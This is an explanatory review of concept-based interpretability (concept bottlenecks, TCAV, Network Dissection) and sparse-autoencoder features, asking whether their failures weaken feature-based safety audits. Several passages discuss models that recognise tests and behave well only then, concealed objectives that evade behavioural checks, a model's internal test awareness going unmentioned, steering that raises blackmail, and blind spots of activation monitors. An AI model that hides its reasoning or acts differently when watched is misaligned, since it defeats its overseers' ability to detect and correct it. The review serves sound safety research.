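# What the failures of concept-based explanation predict for model audits that use sparse-dictionary features

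## Concept-based explanations, sparse dictionaries and safety cases

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute and why they produce the outputs they do. It describes a network through concepts, which are properties of an input that a person can name and that a method treats as present or absent, such as "striped" for a photograph or "this is a test" for a piece of text. Researchers developed the classic methods between about 2017 and 2020, mostly on networks that classify images. Since 2023 they have used a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, to extract many thousands of candidate concepts from language models without naming any in advance, and developers now cite its output when they audit models for deception and similar faults. All of these methods have documented failures, but the record is longer for the older ones.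 How much the older methods' failures predict about sparse autoencoders depends on how much of their machinery the two share.

### Activations and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list belongs to one unit, or neuron. A language model computes such a list at every layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word.

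A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions in the activations. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. To find how far an activation extends along a direction of length 1, researchers multiply each neuron's value by its weight and add the results. Nearly every method below uses this operation, called the dot product.

A developer can obtain all of these numbers. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that experimenters can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. The difficulty is interpreting the numbers. Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers tried to do this by training small classifiers on a layer's activations to test whether they could extract information such as sentence length or grammatical category. *Understanding AI from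 the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, and adds that the field still has to consider carefully what can be concluded from its presence. A layer may contain information about sentence length even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information from that layer.

### Concept bottleneck models

One way to make sure that a network uses named concepts is to build it so that it has no alternative. A concept bottleneck model predicts the named concepts first and its final answer from those concepts only. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

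ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the input, g(x) is a list of concept scores, one for each named concept, and f turns the scores into an answer. In their medical example x is a knee x-ray, the scores cover ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. In their other example 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the wing, lead to one of 200 species of bird. Someone has to annotate the training examples with all of these concepts, which is the main cost of the design.

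The two halves can learn in three ways. Under independent training, f learns from the human annotations while g separately learns to predict them, and the halves meet only when the finished model runs. Under sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from the scores that g actually produces. Joint training adjusts both halves at once to minimise, over all training examples,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

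Here L_Y measures the error in the final answer y, L_C measures the error in each concept score against its annotation cⱼ, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concept term disappears, leaving an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

The choice of training method affects what the scores mean. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the scores closest to their human meaning, but f learns from true annotations and then has to work with noisy predictions. In the bird experiment of Koh and colleagues, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with about 24% for the other two bottlenecks and 17.5% for a standard network. Letting the final task reshape the concepts closed most of the gap between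 the bottlenecks and the standard network. On the x-rays there was no such gap, and the sequential and joint bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard network.

In return, the user can correct the model's concept scores. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that score, and f recomputes the grade. Correcting two concepts this way cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But when the same researchers set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, putting in the true concept values made the grades slightly worse. That model's scores were still labelled with the concepts' names, but f had learned to use other information in them.

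Leakage is information in a concept score beyond the concept the score is named for, and the form of the score affects how much leakage is possible. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.83, from hard labels, which a threshold turns into yes or no. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, also use the terms to describe training. Their "hard" models have binary scores and independent training, and their "soft" models have probabilities and joint training.

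### Finding concepts in a finished model

Most networks have no concept bottleneck, and retraining a large one around a list of annotated concepts is rarely practical. The alternative is to run the finished model on a probe dataset, which is a set of labelled examples used to find or name the model's concepts.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a concept, such as "striped". An analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, feeds both to the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns the boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side.

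To connect the vector with a class such as "zebra", the analyst takes each zebra photograph x and asks how the network's zebra output would change if the activation moved a very small step along v. This is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the activation and h is the part of the network that turns it into the zebra output. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above zero. If the output rises for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9. Only the sign counts, so a photograph on which stripes matter enormously weighs the same as one on which they barely matter.

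Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer "dotted" scored high for zebras, and this test removed it. The links that survived were often sensible (red for fire engines, stripes for zebras) and sometimes uncomfortable, such as a strong link between "female" and the class "apron". To check TCAV against a known answer, they also trained networks on pictures with captions written into the image, then tested them without the captions to see which cue each network had relied on. The TCAV scores closely tracked the results.

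A vector of this kind is still weaker than a bottleneck. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover the bird attributes from a standard network, the average concept error was about 9%, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models. They also note that finding a direction that predicts a concept well is not enough to know how to change that concept alone inside the network.

Network Dissection starts from the other end, with a neuron that needs a name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled Broden, a collection of images in which annotations mark the pixels that show each of more than a thousand colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. They record where in the images a unit responds, and set a threshold so high that the unit exceeds it at only 0.5% of all locations. The region above the threshold counts as the unit's guess. For every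 concept they then compare that region with the annotated one, over the whole dataset:

score = area that the two regions share ÷ area that they cover together

If the regions share 200 pixels and together cover 600, the score is 0.33. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the highest-scoring one. At the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, human raters accepted 71% of these automatic names and 91% of names written by people. At the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few words for the simple patterns found there. Bau and colleagues write that the method is only as good as its dataset, since a unit that tracks something absent from Broden gets a poor score or a wrong name. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023)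 raises the separate concern that a match shows where a unit responds but not whether the network uses the unit in that role. Testing this would require removing the unit.

In the same work, Bau and colleagues replaced a layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them. This rotation loses no information and leaves the network just as able to classify, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So in that network, individual neurons were better places to look for concepts than arbitrary directions.

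### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons turned out to be a poor unit for describing language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few properties are active at a time. If that account is right, researchers should look for these directions instead of studying individual neurons.

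A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The full set is the dictionary, and each entry is a feature, with a direction that stays the same and a strength that varies with the input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a compact version:

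c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ

The activation is x. The rows of M are the feature directions f₁ to fₘ, each of length 1, so Mx is the list of dot products between x and each direction. The SAE adds an offset b, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. This gives the sparse code c, the list of feature strengths. The second line rebuilds the activation from c as x̂, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

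Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term, the squared length of the error, penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features or using them strongly, and α sets the trade-off between the two. Neither term refers to anything a human would recognise as a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) therefore treats whether an SAE recovers a particular structure in the model as a separate question from how well it meets this objective.

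As an invented example, suppose a layer has three neurons, the SAE has four features, and every offset is −1. A prompt that reads like an exam question produces the activation x = (3.8, 3.4, 2).

| Feature, with an invented label | Direction | Dot product with x | Strength after the offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exam instructions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Direct address to the reader | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
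| 3. Deadlines | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4. French text | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.68 | 0 |

The sparse code is (4, 1, 0, 0). It decodes to 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.4, 3.2, 1), leaving a reconstruction error of (1.4, 0.2, 1). The error's squared length is 3 and the activation's is 30, so the SAE has lost a tenth of the activation's squared length.

Strengths of 5, 2 and 1 on the first three features would reconstruct x exactly, but α determines whether this code or the sparse one has the lower training loss. With α = 2, the loss is 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 for the sparse code and 0 + 2 × 8 = 16 for the exact one. With α = 0.2, the losses are 4 and 1.6, so the exact code has the lower loss. The table shows the effect of the penalty at α = 2. Features 1 and 2 are weaker than their dot products, and the deadline feature is zero although the activation extends one unit in its direction. Lamsiyah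 and colleagues confirm that a penalty of this type shrinks the strengths, and they list later designs that avoid this by learning a threshold for each feature or by fixing how many features may be active.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 131,072 for Meta's Llama-3-8B. They used 500 million tokens of web text. Different text would have produced different activations for the SAEs to compress.

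Training gives features numbers but no names, so each feature needs a label, a short description of what it represents. For dictionaries of this size, a language model usually writes the labels. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model writes a description after reading passages on which the feature is active. A language model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. For the first five features of one early layer, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The convincing label "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, while the label for words with the letter W scored 0.55. How convincing a label sounds therefore seems to be a weak guide to how well it predicts. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature description a hypothesis. It has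 weak support if it rests only on hand-picked activating passages, and better support if it also holds up on near misses, which are texts that resemble the concept but aren't examples of it.

Finally, an experimenter can intervene by steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction in the activations while the model runs, to see what changes. In the example above, raising "exam instructions" from 4 to 6 means adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) to x. Adding this to the original activation is better than adding it to the rebuilt one, which would mix the feature's effect with the damage from the reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues report an intervention whose effect fits the feature's label. Removing a feature that is active on apostrophes mainly lowered the model's tendency to continue with "s", as in "let's".

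### Safety cases and the claims they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The paper also notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

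*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for an advanced model. Its top claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and it breaks down into smaller claims about particular dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

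The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. An audit that uses features can have the same gap. A logged strength of 3.1 for feature 20,417 on some prompt is evidence, but it supports a claim about the model only together with reasons to think that the label is right, that the feature responds when it should, and whatever else the claim needs.

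Suppose a developer worries that a model behaves well only when it can tell that it is in a test. Features could enter the safety case through three kinds of claim:

- A presence claim holds that a feature fired and so the model represented the concept. Example: the feature with the label "this is a test" was active on the evaluation prompts, so the model represented them as a test.
- An absence claim holds that no such feature fired and so the model did not represent the concept. Example: no feature about tests was active on those prompts, so the good behaviour came from a model that did not take them for a test.
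- A causal claim holds that the feature drove the behaviour. Example: the model refused a harmful request because the test feature was active, and would have complied without it.

A presence claim requires a correct label, and a causal claim also requires an intervention, because a feature can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. An absence claim has the strictest requirements for the dictionary: it must contain a feature for the concept, and that feature must activate whenever the model represents the concept. The deadline feature in the worked example fails the second requirement, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn more generally against equating an inactive feature with absent information.

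Yet Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found a growing demand for reviewable evidence of such things as the absence of hidden objectives. They argue that behavioural tests cannot supply this evidence, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They conclude that evidence from inside the model is necessary, but that interpretability is not mature enough to provide it alone.

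### How the parts correspond

Some of the older concept-based methods and SAEs share a formal description. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and fits bottleneck models, TCAV and Network Dissection into a single scheme. The scheme also covers methods that, like SAEs, discover concepts by encoding and decoding a model's activations. It includes a measure of completeness, the degree to which a set of concepts is enough to recover the model's outputs. Completeness is as meaningful for 131,072 features as for ten findings on an x-ray.

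The largest difference is the order of finding and naming concepts. In the older methods, people choose the words first and then train or search for something that fits them, so a single set of labelled examples both locates the concept and names it. An SAE learns the directions first and the words come afterwards, so the features depend on the training text, while their names depend on a second set of data, the labelling examples.

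| Role | Concept-based explanation | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of available concepts | Concept list, which people draw up in advance | Dictionary, which the SAE learns from activations |
| Link between an entry and a word | Annotation: people mark the examples that show the concept | Feature label: usually a language model describes examples that activate the feature |
| Data behind the explanation | Probe dataset | The SAE's training text, together with the labelling examples |
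| Reading for one input | Concept score | Feature strength |
| Direction in the activations | Concept activation vector | Feature direction |

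## Three views on whether the earlier failures carry over

A failure of one method carries over to another only if they share whatever caused it. If concept scores misled people because a list of directions is a poor description of what a network computes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should mislead them in the same way. If the cause was a short list of concepts and training that rewarded correct final answers, SAEs may avoid the failure, because they have neither. A third view is that SAEs may share some of these faults and still be useful for work in which the faults do little harm. Each view has advocates, but most are arguing about whether SAEs are worth the effort, and few compare SAEs with the older methods.

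### The same problem under different constraints

One paper does make the comparison. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write that methods with and without human labels "differ not in kind but in how they select this cone". To build a cone, take a set of directions D₁ to D_c and add them together in any amounts, as long as no amount is negative. The cone contains every point that such a sum can reach:

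v = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + α_cD_c, with every α ≥ 0

In a plane, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the upper right quarter. The point (3, 2) lies inside it, but (−1, 2) lies outside because reaching it would take a negative amount of the first direction.

Feature strengths in an SAE are never negative, so its reconstructions of activations stay inside the cone of its features. A concept bottleneck model also has one direction per concept and non-negative scores, since it squeezes each direction's dot product with the activation into the range 0 to 1. Rocchi and colleagues fit a whole family of bottlenecks into this cone description, including one design that uses an SAE's features as its concepts. The description suits SAEs better than bottlenecks, because SAE training penalises the difference between the activation and the weighted sum of the directions. A bottleneck only uses its directions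 to compute scores for a classifier, and nothing in its training requires the sum to resemble the activation.

If the two methods look for the same structure, an SAE's features should be able to rebuild the directions that a bottleneck learned from human labels. For each labelled concept's direction v, Rocchi and colleagues look for the non-negative amounts that minimise

‖v − (α₁f₁ + … + αₘfₘ)‖² + λ(α₁ + … + αₘ)

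where f₁ to fₘ are the SAE's features and λ penalises using many of them. This has the same form as the SAE's own training objective, with a concept direction in place of the activation.

The invented four-feature dictionary from the previous section illustrates the test. The direction (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) equals 0.6 × "exam instructions" plus 0.8 × "direct address", so two features rebuild it exactly. The direction (0, 0, −1) cannot be rebuilt, because no feature in that dictionary has a negative third number, and the best sum is zero. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. For this pair, with λ close to zero, it is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

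Coverage does not measure whether single features match single concepts, so the paper adds other measures. R² measures how well a linear formula predicts the concept scores from all the feature strengths together, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The paper also matches each feature to the concept it correlates with best, then uses an F1 score, from 0 to 1, to compare the 20 most active features on an image with the 20 most active concepts. As a control, the paper applies the same measures to an untrained SAE with random directions. The table gives the trained SAE's result first and the untrained one's second.

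| Image network and dataset | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 |

The untrained SAE has higher coverage than the trained one every time. Its random directions are scattered over the whole space, so non-negative sums of them reach almost anywhere, including the labelled concepts. Rocchi and colleagues therefore treat coverage as meaningless on its own, and the trained SAE does better on the other measures. Coverage also depends heavily on the type of SAE. On the bird images with DINOv2, an ordinary SAE covered 0.75 of the labelled directions, while one that keeps only a fixed number of features active covered 0.14.

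The gap between R² and F1 matters more for an audit, because audits usually cite individual features. A high R² means that the full list of feature strengths contains information about the labelled concepts. The low F1 scores mean that the most active features on an image seldom correspond to its most active concepts. F1 is a harsh measure, since it assigns every feature to some labelled concept even if the feature tracks a property that no annotator listed. The results also come from image networks and from dictionaries with about twice as many features as the activation has numbers. The main language-model dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had eight times as many.

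Rocchi and colleagues want to use human labels as a partial check on SAEs, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well and the reconstruction error cannot identify the meaningful one. They do not conclude that SAEs inherit the failures of bottlenecks, but their reason for wanting the check also supports the more pessimistic view. Annotators chose the directions in the older methods and a sparsity penalty determines them in an SAE, in both cases without regard to what the rest of the network does with them.

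Critics of decomposing one layer's activations in isolation mainly object that activations reflect the data as well as the model. If two properties usually occur together in the training text, they leave a pattern in the activations whether or not later layers use it, and encoding that pattern helps a sparse autoencoder meet its training objective. The older work on small classifiers had the same problem.

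The penalty can also lead a dictionary to combine variables that the model keeps separate. Suppose a model represents a prompt's subject (code or medicine) and its setting (test or real use), and later layers read the two separately. Each has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the other. A dictionary with separate entries for "code", "medicine", "test" and "real use" needs two active features of strength 1 on every prompt, for a total of 2. A dictionary with combined entries such as "coding test" needs only one feature of strength √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty is lower for the combined entries, so training favours them. An auditor who searches that dictionary for a "test" feature will not find one.

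With a thousand subjects instead of two, the separate dictionary needs 1,002 entries and the combined one needs 2,000, so a limit on size favours the separate version. The example therefore shows that whether an SAE merges concepts can depend on the dictionary size and penalty strength the researcher chooses, even when the model stays the same. It doesn't prove that SAEs always merge concepts.

### What changes when nobody supplies the labels

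Defenders of SAEs can accept the shared geometry and argue that the older methods went wrong in how they selected directions. Anthropic's early work on dictionaries is the natural starting point for this argument, but Bricken and colleagues presented features as an improvement on neurons, so the contrast with concept bottleneck models is an inference from how the two kinds of model learn.

Joint training of a concept bottleneck encourages leakage because it rewards concept scores for carrying any extra information that improves the final answer. SAE training lacks this incentive, since the model is already trained and the SAE's objective has no term for the model's answer. But SAE training does reward features for encoding anything that lowers reconstruction error, whether or not it fits the label someone later attaches.

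The dictionary also replaces the annotators' list with many thousands of features that nobody had to think of beforehand. Some of the best evidence for this advantage comes from researchers who have since cut back their work on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the statement of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a project on why language models make things up. Two researchers came across features that seemed to activate according to whether the model could recall facts about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know the answers to simple questions. Someone listing concepts for factual questions would probably have included people, places and dates, but not whether the model could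 recall facts about a given name.

Training on more data may also make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) less sensitive to unrepresentative examples. A concept activation vector depends on one analyst's collection of photographs, so a few unrepresentative pictures can shift it. An SAE learns from so many activations that a few odd passages have little effect. But this advantage applies only to finding the features. Labelling them relies on far fewer examples, which can be as unrepresentative as the analyst's photographs.

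Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, defends SAEs on more practical grounds. He concedes that they did not help in his own research, where the networks were small enough to analyse by hand, and that they still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations. But he calls the loss of interest in them an overcorrection. Many features are uninterpretable, but a good portion make sense, and many simple properties, such as whether a word starts with A, have a feature that predicts them well. When Anthropic turned up a bridge feature in its language model, the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" talked about the Golden Gate constantly.

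Garriga-Alonso also responds to a damaging experiment by Heap and colleagues, in which SAEs with automatic labels seemed to work as well on randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. He reads this mainly as evidence that automatic labelling is still poor, and expects labelling to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. That is plausible, but it does little to help someone who has to rely on today's labels.

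His best argument is that users can measure an SAE's incompleteness. Researchers who trace the causes of a behaviour can add the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild to their diagram as a separate error node. If this node matters for the behaviour, they know that the features omit something relevant, although they can't tell from the node which concept is missing. Users of a joint bottleneck get no such warning, because the leaked information is inside scores with ordinary names.

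The phrase "without labels" also slightly understates the role of human judgment. Researchers choose the training text, the size of the dictionary and the penalty, and they tend to adjust these until the features look sensible. Their expectations therefore influence the features informally, without leaving the kind of record an annotated dataset provides. Even a large dictionary has a size that is fixed before training, so a missing feature may mean only that there was no room for it.

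In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, questions the need for a dictionary. He argues that superposition, the main reason for training an SAE, was the wrong explanation for the jumbled neurons in an influential image network, and that ordinary design faults caused most of the jumbling. With later design improvements and the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, and presents all of this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, auditors could study the network directly, without reconstruction error. They would still have to name what they found, so the problems that come from naming would remain.

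### Useful leads and weak guarantees

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then moved most of its effort elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable description of any activation. Progress is usually measured by how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active features, but they say they learned little from this about whether such a description was possible. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be fit for a particular use. They learned more from practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing, for example on detecting a known concept in unfamiliar text.

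They call SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", which can turn up hypotheses that a researcher would not have thought of, but they recommend building a dataset when the researcher already knows what to look for. Their leading example comes from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that had learned to recognise tests. The most effective way to suppress this awareness was to subtract a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

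A direction learned from examples with and without a concept is very close to a concept activation vector. DeepMind's advice for concepts that an auditor can already name is therefore a return to the older approach, and it has the older weaknesses, since the direction depends on which examples the auditor picks. Nanda and colleagues themselves raise a version of this worry, which is that a vector meant to capture "this is a test" might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour it appeared to uncover. They doubt this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but think researchers should check for it.

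They are also sceptical of evidence stated only in interpretability terms. Suppose that a feature has some causal effect and activates on passages that suggest awareness of being tested. They give this less weight than a finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail. The second finding connects known prompts with observable behaviour and does not depend on someone's interpretation of a feature.

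Nanda and colleagues think that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect its performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. An investigator can do a great deal with the legible part, but someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden objective also has to consider the tail.

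*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". In a safety case, he would therefore accept some claims that misalignment is present but distrust claims that it is absent. *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, quotes him explaining that he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's complexities to give "robust guarantees".

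The summary of that interview, which Wiblin conducted in July 2025, gives a more hopeful target. Picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. On a simple reading, such a tool would detect a given concept on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the occasions when the model used it. An investigator with many transcripts could do well with that rate. But a developer who took the lack of a detection to mean that the model had not recognised a test would miss 19% of the cases in which it had. The calculation also assumes that the missed concepts are a random selection, but a dictionary may be most likely to lack the model's most unusual concepts.

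Anthropic has moved in a similar direction, for somewhat different reasons. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that auditors can rely less on models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in notable ways, including by attacking real computer systems, and someone has to find out why. Lindsey observes that the answer often depends on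 what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Investigations of something that has already happened call for claims about what was present in the model and what caused its behaviour. Investigators can check these claims against transcripts and further experiments. They have much less evidence for checking a claim that a model has no dangerous tendency. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

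*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does not use a dictionary. One copy of a language model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods, but they note that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The objective is to rebuild the activation, as with an SAE, so removing the fixed dictionary still leaves open whether the words mean what they appear to mean.

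DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards work in which a false lead does limited damage because someone will test it. This shift tells us something about what they find useful, but it is weak evidence about any particular failure, since a research team may drop a method because it is too expensive or because a simpler one will do. To find out which failures carry over, we have to examine each one separately.

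### Where the views part

The three positions lead to different expectations on five questions:

1. **Does a feature's strength carry information beyond its label?** Defenders point out that no final answer shapes the features. Critics reply that reconstruction also rewards a feature for carrying whatever is useful.
2. **Does a feature fire when its label says it should?** Combined features such as "coding test" would leave gaps that the label "test" conceals. Garriga-Alonso would put much of the blame on the labels, which can improve without a new dictionary.
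3. **Does the dictionary contain everything that drives the behaviour?** A large dictionary avoids the annotators' short list, and an error node can reveal that something is missing. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the error is going away.
4. **Does the explanation change with the data and the training run?** More text should make the features less dependent on a few examples, but many dictionaries can fit the same activations.
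5. **Does changing a feature change behaviour as its label predicts?** Golden Gate Claude suggests that it can. Nanda and colleagues warn that networks partly repair themselves after an intervention, which makes the result harder to read.

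## Whether a concept score carries hidden extra information

Koh and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020, when putting the true concept values into one of their x-ray models made its grades slightly worse. Within a year, two other groups had designed tests to measure how much information a concept score can carry beyond its concept, and to check whether training on the final answer caused it. The question about training matters most for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because they aren't trained on a final answer.

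### How researchers found leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee x-rays to train bottlenecks with one concept instead of ten. A single finding, such as bone spurs, is a weak predictor of the overall severity of arthritis, so a model that predicts the grade from that finding alone should do badly. To measure how badly, they also trained an "oracle" that predicts the grade from only the true value of the finding. The table gives the typical error in the grade, and its middle column gives the range over the ten single-concept models.

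| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle with true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. In the most extreme case, its error was 0.44, while using the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, so the score named after a clinical finding was mostly an estimate of the grade.

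Margeloiu and colleagues blame joint training. They describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle, and suggest that independent training may be the only safe kind. But the sequential model's error was slightly lower than the oracle's on nine of the ten concepts, and equal on the other. The differences are small, but they hint that some extra information gets through even when g is trained without the grades.

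Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values carried no information. They trained g to predict the concepts, froze it, and trained f to predict odd or even from g's two probabilities. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but f reached 69%.

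This happens because g's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary g has learned for the concept. Two images might get 0.002 and 0.0005, which both mean "not a 4", but the difference gives some information about where the images lie. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main axis along which the images vary, and position on that axis alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. So f only had to learn which low probabilities go with odd digits.

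In a further experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. They divided the space of images with random flat boundaries and defined each concept as being on a given side of one boundary. They then compared two classifiers of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, one given yes-or-no concept values and the other given g's probabilities.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
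|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar classifier that saw all the pixels reached 99%, so a hundred meaningless concepts preserved most of what the task needed. Good predictions from concept scores are therefore poor evidence that the concepts are related to the answer. Accuracy in the yes-or-no column also rises well above chance, because enough yes-or-no questions will identify an image fairly precisely, whatever the questions are.

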